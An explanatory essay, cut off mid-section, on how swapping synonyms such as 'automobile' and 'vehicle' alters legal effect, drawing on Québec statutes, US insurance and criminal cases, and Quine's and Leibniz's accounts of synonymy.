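# Legal meaning and ordinary meaning: why swapping a synonym can change what a legal text does

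## Synonyms, extension and legal effect

Legal texts are often hard to read, and a common remedy is to replace difficult words with easier synonyms. This can change the legal effect of a statute, contract or insurance policy, meaning the duties, rights, permissions, coverage or liability that its wording produces on given facts. Two words that a general reader treats as interchangeable can produce different effects.

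A statute is a law that a legislature passed, and it binds the people it covers whether or not they agreed to it. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce between the people who made it. An insurance policy is a contract in which an insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of loss in return for a premium.

Many replacements do no harm. Lawyers call a contract "void ab initio" when in law it never had any effect. Write Limited's *Unravelling legal jargon*, a word list on the website of New Zealand's District Courts, gives "from the start" as the plain alternative to "ab initio". The English phrase translates the Latin, so using "void from the start" instead is unlikely to change the outcome of a dispute.

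Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" in Québec's *Automobile Insurance Act* (1977) would bring bicycles under rules that the legislature wrote for cars. Under the Act, a pedal bicycle is not an automobile, because muscles propel it, but it is a vehicle.

Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, use "vehicle" and "automobile" to show how legal language differs from everyday language. They are computer scientists and legal scholars at Université Laval in Québec who study software that simplifies insurance contracts, and they write that the two words share the same meaning in common language. This is slightly overstated, since nobody calls a bicycle an automobile in common language either. But people do say "vehicle" when they plainly mean a car ("please move your vehicle"), and the listener infers which kind of vehicle is meant. This works in conversation but fails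 in a statute, and separating the different relations that people loosely call synonymy helps explain why.

### Four relations that pass for synonymy

"Groundhog" and "woodchuck" name the same animal but differ in style, so they are not full synonyms by the strict standard in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (Edmonds and Hirst, 2002), a study of how a computer might choose among words with similar meanings. Under that standard, a speaker must be able to swap the two words wherever they share a sense without changing the sentence's truth, its meaning or its effect on the listener. Edmonds and Hirst think such pairs are very rare and mostly confined to regional variants and technical vocabulary. When a language has two words for exactly one meaning, speakers tend to drop one or give it a new shade of meaning.

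Near-synonyms, such as "woods" and "forest", are far more common than exact synonyms. A forest is larger and wilder and usually further from town, but there is no sharp line between the two. Near-synonyms can differ in what they denote, in style, in the attitude they express ("skinny" against "slim") and in the words they combine with. In a legal text, the kind of difference matters a great deal. "Commence" and "begin" differ in formality, which would rarely affect the outcome of a case. But a ban on fires in "woods" could well cover a few acres of trees behind a housing estate that a ban on fires in a "forest" would not. Write Limited's list includes a swap of this riskier kind, "natural disaster" for "an act of God". Lawyers use "act of God" for a natural event that no reasonable foresight could have guarded against, so a river that floods badly every spring may cause a natural disaster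 that is not an act of God.

"Automobile" and "vehicle" are related as a word and its broader term, like "dog" and "animal". In *Word Senses and WordNet*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) list "car" and "automobile" as synonyms but class "vehicle" as a broader term, or hypernym, for "car". In symbols, B is a broader term for A if ∀x (A(x) ⇒ B(x)), meaning that everything that is an A is also a B, though not the reverse.

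Every car is a vehicle, so swapping the words is easy in conversation. If "she parked her car outside" is true, "she parked her vehicle outside" is also true, though less specific. But "every car must have a seat belt" does not entail "every vehicle must have a seat belt", and "no cars in the park" is a much milder rule than "no vehicles in the park". Statutes, contracts and policies are full of "every", "any" and "no", so a swap that is safe in a description can be unsafe in these texts. Which party it hurts depends on where the word appears. Replacing "automobiles" with "vehicles" in an insurer's promise to pay for damage widens the cover, while the same change in a list of exclusions narrows it.

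Finally, two words may share one sense but differ in others. "Big plane" and "large plane" mean the same thing, but "big sister" and "large sister" do not, because "big" can mean "older" and "large" cannot. Jurafsky and Martin conclude that synonymy holds between senses rather than between words. Write Limited handles this well with "discharge". It suggests "carry out", "release" and "end", and advises writers to be specific, because people discharge duties, prisoners and contracts. For "demise" it suggests only "death". That suits a life-insurance policy, but in a lease "demise" means the landlord's grant of the property to the tenant.

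### Extension and the substitution test

Most of these comparisons depend on which things a word applies to. Philosophers call this the word's extension. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) defined it as the class of all entities of which a term is true. The extension of "vehicle" includes all automobiles and many other things.

Gottfried Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, held that two terms are the same if one can replace the other without altering the truth of any statement. Philosophers still describe such a replacement as *salva veritate*, "with truth unharmed". This classic test needs no theory of what meanings are. Leibniz's example was "triangle" and "trilateral", because any of Euclid's theorems about triangles stays true with either word. The pair from Québec fails the test, since "no automobile runs on muscle power alone" is true but becomes false when "vehicle"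 replaces "automobile".

Quine, an American philosopher and logician, asked whether passing this test really amounts to having the same meaning. He found trouble in both directions.

The test is too strict in one respect, because it rejects even clear synonyms such as "bachelor" and "unmarried man". "Unmarried man" cannot replace "bachelor" in "bachelor of arts", and the sentence "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" becomes false after the swap. Quine allowed that such cases could be set aside by treating "bachelor of arts" as a single indivisible word, though this requires an account of what counts as a word. A drafter can treat fixed phrases as single words without settling that question. Replacing every "attorney" in a document with "lawyer" would turn "power of attorney" into "power of lawyer", and the person who holds a power of attorney need not be a lawyer.

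The test is too lenient in another respect. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension. In a language made up only of plain factual statements, one could then swap the two phrases everywhere without making a true statement false, even though they differ in meaning.

A language that includes "necessarily" can distinguish phrases that apply to the same things. "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true, but it becomes false if "creatures with a kidney" replaces the second "creatures with a heart". Quine objected that "necessarily", in the sense needed here, already means something like "true by virtue of meaning", so using it to explain sameness of meaning presupposes what is to be explained.

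Quine attacked the belief in a clean boundary between truths of meaning and truths of fact, but he conceded that for most purposes agreement in extension is the nearest thing to synonymy that anyone need care about. In law it is not quite near enough, because legal texts govern facts that have not happened yet. Suppose a lease obliges a farmer to vaccinate "every sheep on the farm". As long as the farm holds only sheep, "every animal on the farm" picks out the same creatures and requires the same work. If the farmer then buys a goat, only the second wording requires vaccinating it.

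### Legal equivalence

Translators of legislation have long faced this problem, because some countries enact each law in several languages and treat every version as equally authentic. Šarcevic explains in *Legal Translation and Translation Theory* that the law presumes these versions are equal in meaning, effect and intent. Lawyers readily admit that equal meaning is seldom achievable, so they expect the translator to produce a text with equal legal effect, one that leads to the same results in practice. Where effect and intent conflict, intent takes priority. Gotti (2016), in *The Translation of Legal Texts*, calls the concern with effect the principle of legal equivalence and credits it to a 1986 work by Beaupré.

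The same idea applies within one language. Two wordings are legally equivalent if no facts that could arise would lead a court to a different result under one than under the other. This is stricter than having the same extension, because it also covers future cases, such as the goat that the farmer has not bought yet. Differences that matter to a linguist, such as tone, do not affect legal equivalence, so "ab initio" and "from the start" can be equivalent despite their very different styles.

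Words that are interchangeable in everyday use may not be interchangeable in a legal text. In section 1 of the Québec Act, "accident" means "any event in which damage is caused by an automobile". A newspaper could correctly report a car crash using either "automobile" or "vehicle". But if the definition said "vehicle", it could also cover a cyclist on a pedal bicycle knocking down a pedestrian in Montréal and breaking her wrist.

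Under the real clause there has been no "accident", so she is not a "victim" within section 6 and has no claim on the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec, the public body that compensates people for road injuries regardless of fault. Any remedy she has is against the cyclist. Under the altered clause each of these conclusions is reversed, and the public scheme owes her compensation if she lives in Québec. That result would also be hard to reconcile with section 10, which generally rules out compensation for injuries from a motor-assisted bicycle, because the scheme would cover injuries from a pedal bicycle but not from one with a motor.

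A judge who noticed this might well refuse to read "vehicle" so widely. But the pedestrian now has an argument she did not have under the original wording, and the two clauses are equivalent only if that argument and every other like it would always fail.

Nobody can check every set of facts that could arise, let alone put each one to a judge. Beauchemin and colleagues accept that the only complete test of a rewording would be to argue it in court, which is close to impossible on a large scale. Most of the law students they hired to compare insurance clauses with simplified versions were reluctant to declare any two sentences equivalent, so the researchers softened the top mark on their scale to mean only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved". One good counterexample, such as the bicycle, is enough to show that two wordings are not equivalent. Confidence that they are equivalent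 comes from looking hard for a counterexample and not finding one. "From the start" is a safe replacement for "ab initio" in this sense.

Finding counterexamples requires knowing where a word gets its meaning in the text at hand. A word's ordinary meaning is what it conveys to a competent general reader in its context. A term of art is a word or phrase with a technical legal meaning settled by court decisions, statutes or long professional use, such as "demise" in a lease. A defined term is a word whose meaning is assigned by the document or a statute governing it. "Accident" is a defined term in the Québec Act, and its definition excludes a fall down the stairs, which any ordinary reader would call an accident.

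### Operative and explanatory text

How much harm a loose synonym does also depends on whether it appears in operative or explanatory text. Operative text is the wording that has legal effect. Explanatory text describes or summarises that wording and has no legal effect of its own.

British legislation keeps operative text separate from explanation. The provisions of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the United Kingdom's statute on self-driving vehicles, are law, or will be once ministers bring them into force. The Department for Transport warns in its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) that the notes are not part of the Act and that Parliament has not endorsed them. Cabinet Office guidance, which a parliamentary committee quotes in the UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*, describes such notes as a way to make a bill accessible to people without legal training,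 not as a substitute for the bill. If an official wrote "car" in the notes where the Act has "vehicle", some van owners might be misinformed, but the Act would still cover their vans. The same change in the Act itself could exclude them.

The United States Supreme Court drew a similar line in *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011). Federal law requires employers to give staff a readable summary of their pension plan, and a lower court had ordered changes to CIGNA's plan after finding that the company had misled its employees about it. SCOTUSblog reported that the Court rejected the government's argument that the summary's terms were part of the plan. The Court said that statements in a summary are communications "about the plan", not terms of the plan, and that the provision the lower court had relied on allows judges to enforce a plan as it stands, not to rewrite it to match the summary. The justices pointed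 to another section of the same statute under which a court might still give the employees some relief.

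## A worked example: automobile, motor vehicle and vehicle

Québec law distinguishes "automobile" from "vehicle", but not quite as Beauchemin and colleagues describe. Citing the province's *Highway Safety Code*, the statute on driving, licences and registration, they write that an automobile is any vehicle moved by "mechanical force", while a vehicle may move by "mechanical or human force". They correctly conclude that a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. However, the Code has no such definition of "vehicle", and anyone choosing a replacement word for a Québec text needs to know the Code's actual wording.

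### Three terms in Québec law

The closest match to the researchers' account of "automobile" is in a different statute, the *Automobile Insurance Act*. Section 1, in the Québec Official Publisher's text, defines an automobile as "any vehicle propelled by any power other than muscular force" that is adapted for transportation on public highways but not on rails. A locomotive moves by mechanical force, so it would be an automobile under their paraphrase but not under the Act.

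According to the UPA's *Guide de la sécurité routière pour le monde agricole*, a handbook on road law from Québec's farmers' union, the road safety statutes do not define "véhicule" on its own, and its meaning depends on the word attached to it. By the handbook's count, the Code has eight kinds of vehicle, including heavy vehicles and off-highway vehicles, and the most important is the "véhicule routier" ("road vehicle"). The Gouvernement du Québec's *The Meaning of “Road Vehicle”* (2013), a bulletin for taxpayers, restates the Code's definition of a road vehicle as a motor vehicle that can travel on a highway, excluding power-assisted bicycles, electric wheelchairs and vehicles that run only on rails. An express provision also includes trailers, although they have no engine.

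A pedal bicycle has no motor, so it is not a road vehicle. The Code lists bicycles separately from road vehicles. For example, one provision, as the legislature reworded it in 2002, names farm tractors, slow-moving road vehicles, horse-drawn vehicles and bicycles. *Riding Your Bicycle*, a Canadian legal text, notes that Québec's traffic law refers to bicycles throughout without defining the term.

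A bicycle is still a vehicle in Québec, for a simpler reason than the one the researchers give. When a legislature leaves a word undefined, readers use its ordinary meaning, and the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" includes bicycles. The *Automobile Insurance Act* supports this reading because it limits "automobile" to vehicles with some power other than muscle, a limit that would be unnecessary if no vehicles ran on muscle.

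"Automobile" and "road vehicle" are defined terms, while "vehicle" is an ordinary word that covers more than either. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" adds bicycles, while replacing it with "road vehicle" excludes bicycles but adds trailers, which do not propel themselves. The researchers' paraphrase would be more accurate in Saskatchewan, where provincial law defines a vehicle as a device in, on or by which a person or thing may travel on a highway.

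Electric bicycles show how a few words in a definition can change a vehicle's legal status. A bicycle with an electric motor looks like a motor vehicle that can travel on a highway. *An Act to amend the Highway Safety Code and other legislative provisions* (2002), in the Gazette officielle du Québec, allowed power-assisted bicycles on public roads under certain conditions. It added "a power-assisted bicycle" to the exceptions to "road vehicle" and removed such bicycles from the definition of "motorcycle". The change affected sales tax too, because Québec's sales tax statute uses the Code's definition. The tax bulletin applies the exclusion from 3 September 2002. It also treats a car too badly damaged to drive as a road vehicle, because "can be driven on a highway" does not require the individual vehicle to be roadworthy.

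Perhaps unexpectedly, a motorcycle appears to be an "automobile" under the Act, because it runs on an engine and suits public highways, and the definition mentions neither wheels nor bodywork. Section 10 suggests that the drafters meant the word to be wide. It denies compensation for some injuries from farm tractors, snowmobiles and motor-assisted bicycles, but restores it when the accident also involves a moving automobile "other than a vehicle mentioned in those subparagraphs". The words "other than" would be pointless unless at least some of those machines could be automobiles.

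Revenu Québec, the province's tax authority, uses a much narrower term. Its *Véhicule automobile* defines a "véhicule automobile" as a self-propelled road vehicle with at least four wheels and a net mass under 4,000 kilograms, which leaves out motorcycles and farm tractors. A motorcyclist in Montréal therefore seems to be riding an "automobile" for injury compensation but not a "véhicule automobile" for tax purposes.

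### "Motor vehicle" as a compromise

A drafter who finds "automobile" too old-fashioned and "vehicle" too wide might settle on "motor vehicle", but what that term covers also varies between jurisdictions. Revenu Québec's *Road Vehicle* uses "motor vehicle" as the English name for the four-wheeled class and lists motorcycles as a different kind of road vehicle. In neighbouring Ontario, the definition the government gives to drivers includes motorcycles, motor-assisted bicycles and any other vehicle driven by something other than muscular power, but excludes farm tractors, power-assisted bikes and road-building machines, among others. The State of Ohio's definition also covers vehicles driven by power other than muscular power, but excludes motorized bicycles, electric bicycles and farm machinery.

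A farm tractor is a road vehicle in Québec but not a motor vehicle in Ontario or Ohio, and a motor-assisted bicycle is a motor vehicle in Ontario but not a road vehicle in Québec. Readers could not work out these classifications from the ordinary meanings of the words. Farmers in particular often use words differently from the statutes, so the UPA's handbook tells them to classify each machine separately under each statute.

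### Motorcycles and the word "automobile"

American courts have interpreted "automobile" mostly in insurance disputes, often over policies that did not define the word. Many have held that, without a definition like Québec's, it does not include motorcycles.

In *Deardorff, Admr. v. Cont. L. Ins. Co.* (1930), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered an accident policy that paid if its holder, a man named Deardorff, died or became disabled in the wreck of a "private automobile, motor-driven car or horse-drawn vehicle" while he was riding in it or driving it. The accident involved a motorcycle. The court ruled for the insurer, reasoning that an automobile is a "car" in ordinary speech and that nobody would think of calling a motorcycle either one. It added that "vehicle" is a much broader term, which would include both motorcycles and bicycles, and that "motor vehicle" would also include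 a motorcycle.

The court also thought the insurer had a good reason for the narrow words, because motorcycles were more dangerous than cars, especially to their riders. This supports the reading, but less strongly than the argument from ordinary speech, since an insurer that wants to avoid a risk can say so in an exclusion.

A year earlier the Supreme Court of North Carolina had rejected a claim on very similar wording. A police motorcycle officer in Winston-Salem collided with a truck on 11 August 1927 and died four days later. His policy covered injuries in a "motor-driven car in which insured is riding or driving". A separate clause covered pedestrians hit by a "vehicle" powered by steam, electricity, gasoline, a horse or various other means. The claimant argued that the wider wording also applied to riders, but the court read the two clauses separately. The policy would therefore have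 covered the officer if a motorcycle had hit him while he was on foot, but it did not cover him while he was riding one.

The North Carolina court adopted the reasoning of a New Jersey court that the insurer would have written "motor-driven vehicles" if it had meant to include motorcycles. The insurer had used "vehicles" just before, in "horse-drawn vehicles", and then switched to "cars". The New Jersey judges also pointed to the preposition, since people ride "in" a car but "on" a motorcycle.

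Later drafting gave claimants more to argue from. In a 1979 North Carolina appeal, the owner of a truck and a car wanted his liability policies to cover claims from a motorcycle accident. The policies covered any "non-owned automobile". They defined a "private passenger automobile" as having four wheels but put no such limit on a non-owned one, so he argued that a non-owned automobile could have two. The trial court ruled for him, but the appeal court reversed, holding that omitting "four wheel" did not bring in motorcycles because the word "automobile" already excluded them.

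The same narrow reading helps the policyholder when the word appears in an exclusion. In *Texas Casualty Insurance Company v. Wyble* (Pope, 1960), a Texas appeal court considered a claim for the medical expenses of a boy hit by an automobile while riding a motor scooter. His father's policy covered family members struck by an automobile, but excluded injuries suffered while occupying certain automobiles that the family owned. To rely on the exclusion, the insurer had to argue that the scooter was an automobile. The court said that "automobile" is narrower than "vehicle" or "motor vehicle", that several courts had held it too narrow to include a motorcycle, and that a scooter is even further from an automobile than a motorcycle is. The father kept his $1,000 judgment.

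Courts sometimes reject the narrow reading when it would favor the claimant. In a 1983 North Carolina case, an uninsured pickup truck hit a young man's motorcycle. His own insurer paid him $15,000 and then asked his father's insurer to share the cost. The father's policy applied only on top of other insurance if the son was occupying an "automobile" that his father did not own. It did not define "automobile" and appeared to use the word interchangeably with "vehicle". The appeal court read "automobile" to include the motorcycle, so the father's insurer paid nothing.

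The court's reasoning depended on where the word appeared in the policy. Earlier courts had kept motorcycles out of "automobile" because they doubted that insurers meant to take on so large a risk. Here the narrow reading would have increased the risk to the father's insurer, and the court thought it would be "bizarre" to treat motorcycles better than cars. This makes commercial sense, but it means that which vehicles count as an "automobile" can vary with the clause. The judges acknowledged contrary decisions elsewhere, and noted that courts in Arizona and New York had read "automobile" to include motorcycles in cover against uninsured drivers, so the narrow reading is usual in America but not universal.

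### When the drafter wrote "vehicle"

Christopher Straub rode an uninsured Harley-Davidson and lived with his mother and Robert Cusack, who had State Farm policies on three cars. After a crash in 2015, he claimed uninsured motorist benefits under those policies, which pay an injured person when the driver at fault has little or no insurance. The policies excluded anyone injured while occupying "a vehicle" that the policyholder or a relative in the household owned, unless it was one of the insured cars or a newly acquired one.

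The policies defined "motor vehicle" as a vehicle with four or more wheels, and Straub argued that the exclusion used "vehicle" in that sense. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled against him in *Straub v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* in January 2017. The plain meaning of "vehicle" includes motorcycles, and the judge would not add "motor" to the clause. The definition counted against Straub, because "a vehicle with four or more wheels" implies that some vehicles have fewer. A similar argument failed in North Carolina in 1979, where the owner also relied on a four-wheel limit in one definition. The argument worked in *Straub* because "vehicle", unlike "automobile", is broad enough to include motorcycles.

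Other Florida judges had taken a similar view. A Florida District Court of Appeal (1981) called a two-wheeled motorcycle "obviously" a land vehicle, which put it within an exclusion in a homeowner's policy. In another case, a trial judge found "vehicle" ambiguous and ruled for a motorcyclist's side, but a Florida District Court of Appeal (2002) disagreed. The policy's uninsured motorist section did not define the word, so the appeal judges looked to a state statute on drivers' financial responsibility.

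The outcome of *Progressive Michigan Insurance Company v Karpinski* (2002), in the Michigan Court of Appeals, depended on typeface. Two people died on a motorcycle, and their estates claimed uninsured motorist benefits under a policy on a van and a car. The policy defined "vehicle" as a land motor vehicle with at least four wheels, weighing no more than 10,000 pounds, but this definition applied only where the word appeared in bold. The exclusion for other vehicles that the family owned had "vehicle" in plain type, so the court gave the word its ordinary meaning, which includes motorcycles, and the estates lost. If the word had been in bold, the exclusion would not have applied to a motorcycle.

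The extra word that Straub wanted determined the outcome of another Michigan case. A driver hit a moped and severely injured the boy riding it, and his mother claimed under her State Farm policy. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* reports that the exclusion depended on the term "motor vehicle", which the court concluded the parties meant narrowly. A moped was not a motor vehicle in that sense, so the exclusion did not apply and the claim survived.

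Definitions in the same contract can also conflict. Sharen Wellman insured a Jeep and a motorcycle on one policy but bought cover against underinsured drivers only for the Jeep. She crashed on the motorcycle, and the insurer relied on an exclusion for any "automobile" of hers without that cover. The main policy's definition of "automobile" covered trucks, trailers, farm equipment and any "other land motor vehicle", which in ordinary use would include a motorcycle. But two other parts of the policy said that a motorcycle was not a "motor vehicle". In *Wellman v McCullough* (2011), the Michigan Court of Appeals could not tell whether those definitions applied to the main policy. It resolved the doubt against the insurer, which had drafted the text, so the exclusion did not apply and Wellman won cover she had not paid for.

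A broad term in a coverage clause can cost an insurer money. An uninsured rider of an electric scooter hit Anna Spangler, whose State Farm policy defined an "uninsured motor vehicle" as a kind of "land motor vehicle". State Farm refused her claim, arguing that the scooter was not a motor vehicle. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida, reversed a ruling in the insurer's favour (Pryor, 2023; Justia, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Anna Bevilacqua Spangler*, 2023). The policy's definition was broader than Florida law required, which the law allows.

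### Aeroplanes and the federal definition

In the best-known American case on "vehicle", William McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a federal court sentenced him to three years in prison under a 1919 statute against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The statute defined "motor vehicle" as an automobile, truck, wagon or motorcycle, or "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, so his conviction depended on whether it is a vehicle.

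In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that an airplane was not a "motor vehicle" under the federal theft statute. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that "vehicle" can cover things that move through air or water. But he reasoned that in everyday speech the word brings to mind something that moves on land, and that a criminal statute should give fair warning in language ordinary people understand. He also pointed to Congress's default definition for federal statutes, now in section 4 of title 1 of the United States Code, which says that "vehicle" includes every kind of carriage or other artificial contrivance that people use, or could use, "as a means of transportation on land". Congress later added aircraft to the theft statute by name.

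The default definition is very broad but covers only transport on land. It includes a bicycle and, on its wording, a wheelbarrow. It does not apply where the context of a particular statute points to another meaning.

### Six things under five texts

The table applies five wordings to six things. "Yes" and "no" are based on the wording or on a decision interpreting it, and "unsettled" means that a lawyer could reasonably argue either side.

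| | "Automobile", Québec *Automobile Insurance Act* | "Road vehicle", Québec *Highway Safety Code* | "Motor vehicle", Ontario | "Automobile", undefined, US insurance policies | "Vehicle", default in US federal statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saloon car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motorcycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Pedal bicycle | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Golf cart | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes | Unsettled | Yes |
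| Farm tractor | Yes, if adapted for highways | Yes | No | Unsettled | Yes |
| Aeroplane | No | No | Probably no | No | No |

Only the saloon car and the aeroplane get much the same result under all five terms. If a drafter tests a replacement word on a saloon car, any of the five will seem to work. The differences are all in the rows between, which list the machines that people litigate over.

Golf carts are hard to classify because several definitions depend on highways, and a golf cart can physically travel on a road but is designed for a golf course. Revenu Québec's *Véhicule routier visé*, on the province's duty on new tyres, lists golf carts, go-karts and lawn tractors among the road vehicles subject to the duty, and leaves out aeroplanes and wheelbarrows. A list for a tyre duty does not settle what the Code means elsewhere. In the United States, a couple with no recreational vehicle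 policy claimed for a golf cart accident under their car insurance. State Farm replied that a golf cart is not a "car", and the question reached the Eleventh Circuit (2013).

The answer for the aeroplane in Ontario is only "probably no" because the definition ends by including any other vehicle that runs on something other than muscular power. That catch-all is much like the one in McBoyle's case, and a court that followed Holmes would read it as limited to land vehicles.

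### How the type of clause sets the direction

Replacing "automobile" with the broader term "vehicle" changes nothing for an ordinary car. It affects only things that "vehicle" covers and "automobile" does not, such as scooters, bicycles and, on the usual American reading, motorcycles. Who benefits from the change depends on the type of clause.

In a coverage clause, the broader word adds protection. Deardorff's insurer promised to pay for accidents in an "automobile" or a "motor-driven car", and a motorcycle was neither. If the promise had covered any "vehicle", it would have included the motorcycle, and the estate would have had a claim. The insurer would have carried a larger risk, presumably for a higher premium.

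In an exclusion, the broader word reduces the policyholder's protection, because an exclusion takes losses out of the insurer's general promise to pay. If the exclusion in Straub's case had said "automobile", it would probably not have applied to his Harley, and he would have kept his claim.

In a prohibition or a duty, the broader word binds more people. Section 202.4 of Québec's *Highway Safety Code*, as the legislature rewrote it in 2002, requires police officers to suspend the licence of anyone in charge of a "road vehicle" with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. This does not cover a cyclist over that limit, because a pedal bicycle is not a road vehicle. If an editor shortened "road vehicle" to "vehicle" for readability, the cyclist could lose a driving licence for 30 days and would have to argue that the legislature did not mean to include bicycles.

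In an exception to a prohibition, the effect reverses again, and a broader term narrows the prohibition. Another 2002 section of the Code bars most people from driving a heavy vehicle, emergency vehicle or taxi with any alcohol in the body, but exempts an "unmarked emergency vehicle". Shortening this to "unmarked vehicle" would also exempt the driver of an unmarked lorry, although the general alcohol limit would still apply.

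These effects follow from how the clauses nest. Suppose an insurer covers the losses in a set *C*, excludes those in *E*, and restores some of the excluded losses, *R*, through an exception to the exclusion. It then pays for

*C* \ (*E* \ *R*),

where the backslash means "without". Enlarging *C* or *R* can only add to what the insurer pays, while enlarging *E* can only reduce it. Put another way, each "except" or "does not apply" between a word and the main promise reverses the effect of broadening that word. The same count works for a prohibition, with people bound in place of losses paid.

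The Wyble policy has all three layers. It covered injuries to a family member while occupying an automobile or after being hit by one (*C*). It excluded injuries while occupying an automobile that the family owned (*E*), but not if this was an "owned automobile", which the policy defined as a private passenger or utility automobile or a trailer belonging to the policyholder (*R*). Changing "automobile" to "vehicle" one layer at a time gives three different results:

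- In the coverage clause alone, the change helps the family. If a cyclist knocked the boy down while he was walking, his medical expenses would now have cover.
- If the exclusion changes as well, the scooter becomes a "vehicle" that the family owns, and the father loses the $1,000 that he won in court.
- If the definition of "owned automobile" also changes, to a private passenger or utility "vehicle", the father can argue that a scooter is a private passenger vehicle and that the exception gives him his cover back.

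So replacing a word consistently throughout a document does not cancel out the change. Here it widens every layer at once, and the net result depends on the accident. Consistency still matters, since a text that alternates between the two words creates new doubts. Beauchemin and colleagues told the law students who marked their simplified clauses that a uniform change from "automobile" to "vehicle" was not a consistency error, but in this policy that change would be enough to reopen the father's claim.

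The rule about direction depends on courts reading the word the same way wherever it appears. In 1983, though, the North Carolina judges gave "automobile" a wider meaning in a clause that limited cover than earlier courts had given it in clauses that granted cover. Such readings sometimes reduce the effect of a badly chosen synonym, but a drafter cannot count on them, as the motorcyclists' losses in Florida and Michigan show.

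Definitions need particular care because other clauses depend on them. In the *Automobile Insurance Act*, a "public highway" is, with some exceptions, land intended for "public automobile traffic". If "vehicle" replaced "automobile", a cycle path could become a public highway. Section 10 denies compensation for an injury from a farm tractor if the accident happens off a public highway and no other automobile is involved. Someone hit by a tractor on a cycle path therefore has no claim under the real wording, but might have one under the altered wording because the accident could then count as happening on a public highway. An editor who looked only at the definition would not see that the change affected compensation.

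## Ordinary meaning and technical meaning in court

Most courts begin with how people ordinarily speak, as the judges did when they decided that "automobile" did not include motorcycles. When a statute or contract leaves a word undefined, judges presume that it has its ordinary meaning unless someone gives a reason to read it differently. Lawyers often have a good reason, because many legal words also have a technical meaning that courts settled long ago. An editor who replaces such a word with a synonym for its everyday meaning may lose the meaning a court would apply.

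### Why judges start with ordinary meaning

Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) traces the presumption in favor of ordinary meaning through the American law of contracts, wills, deeds and patents as well as statutes. California's Civil Code, for instance, requires courts to take the words of a contract "in their ordinary and popular sense".

One reason for the presumption is fair notice. People can obey a rule only if they can find out what it requires, and most read words in their everyday sense. Holmes relied on this when he refused to call an aeroplane a "motor vehicle" in McBoyle v. United States, though he admitted that criminals are unlikely to study a statute before they steal. The argument is weaker for texts that only specialists use, so in patent law the "ordinary" reader is a skilled worker in the relevant field.

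Another reason is democratic authority. Legislators vote on a text, and voters can hold them to account only for what that text conveys to the public. A judge who gives a word an unexpected meaning comes close to amending the law without a vote. For contracts, the argument is instead that the parties chose the words, which are usually the best evidence of what they agreed to.

*Nix v. Hedden* (1893) is the best-known example. In the spring of 1886, four importers named Nix brought tomatoes into New York from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a duty of 10 per cent on vegetables but let fruit in free. The customs collector charged the duty, and the importers sued to get it back.

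The Supreme Court considered three possible meanings of "fruit" and "vegetables". To a botanist, a tomato is a fruit. The Court would have applied a special trade meaning if anyone had proved one, but two witnesses with 30 years in the business testified that the trade used the words much as the dictionaries did. The Court unanimously applied the ordinary meaning. In common speech a tomato is a vegetable, because people eat it with the main part of dinner and not as dessert.

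Both sides had read dictionary definitions aloud at the trial. The importers read those of potatoes, turnips, cabbages and other vegetables that look nothing like a tomato. The collector's lawyer read those of peas, cucumbers, squashes and peppers, which have seeds as a tomato does but which cooks treat as vegetables. The justices used the definitions only as aids to memory and decided from their own knowledge of meals. This method is quick and probably gave the right answer for tomatoes, but it works only if judges use words as other people do.

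### Terms of art

In December 1948, a Michigan scrap collector named Morissette was hunting on an Air Force range when he found heaps of rusting practice-bomb casings. He loaded three tons of them onto his truck in broad daylight, flattened them with a tractor and sold them for $84. Prosecutors charged him under a federal statute that punishes anyone who "embezzles, steals, purloins, or knowingly converts" government property. Morissette said he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge ruled that this was no defence, and the jury convicted him.

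In everyday English, to convert something is to change it into something else. In law, a person converts property by treating it as his own in violation of the owner's rights. Someone who does this by honest mistake still has to compensate the owner in a civil suit. In one case, an appeal court concluded that the crime of knowing conversion also required no guilty mind, because Congress had not mentioned one.

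In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson noted that theft had been a crime long before there were statutes about it, and that state courts had consistently required a guilty intent even where a theft statute did not mention one. When Congress borrows a term with that kind of history, he wrote, it presumably "adopts the cluster of ideas that were attached to each borrowed word", unless it says otherwise. Silence about intent therefore left the old requirement in place. The word "knowingly" supported the same conclusion, since a man who truly believes that property is abandoned does not know the facts that make taking it a conversion.

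The presumption depends on the term having an inherited legal meaning. Jackson contrasted theft with newer regulatory offences, such as selling adulterated milk, where courts had no such meaning to draw on. In those cases, they had often read a statute's silence about intent to mean that intent was not required.

The government also objected that, on this reading, "converts" merely repeated "steals". Jackson replied that conversion is the wider term. An official who lawfully holds public money but mixes it with his own, when he has a duty to keep it separate, converts the money without stealing it.

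Suppose an editor had modernised the clause to the seemingly equivalent "takes or uses government property without permission". Morissette admitted taking the casings without permission, so he would have had to persuade the Court to add a requirement of guilty intent to plain words with no legal history.

The rule saves drafters from spelling out centuries of case law every time they use a word like "steal", but a lay reader cannot see the legal meaning the word carries. In Morissette's case the technical meaning protected the defendant, though in other cases it can punish people without warning.

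### When a word has both meanings

The presumptions in favor of ordinary meaning and technical meaning conflict when a word has both an everyday sense and a legal one. Judges then look to context, and they often disagree about which sense it supports.

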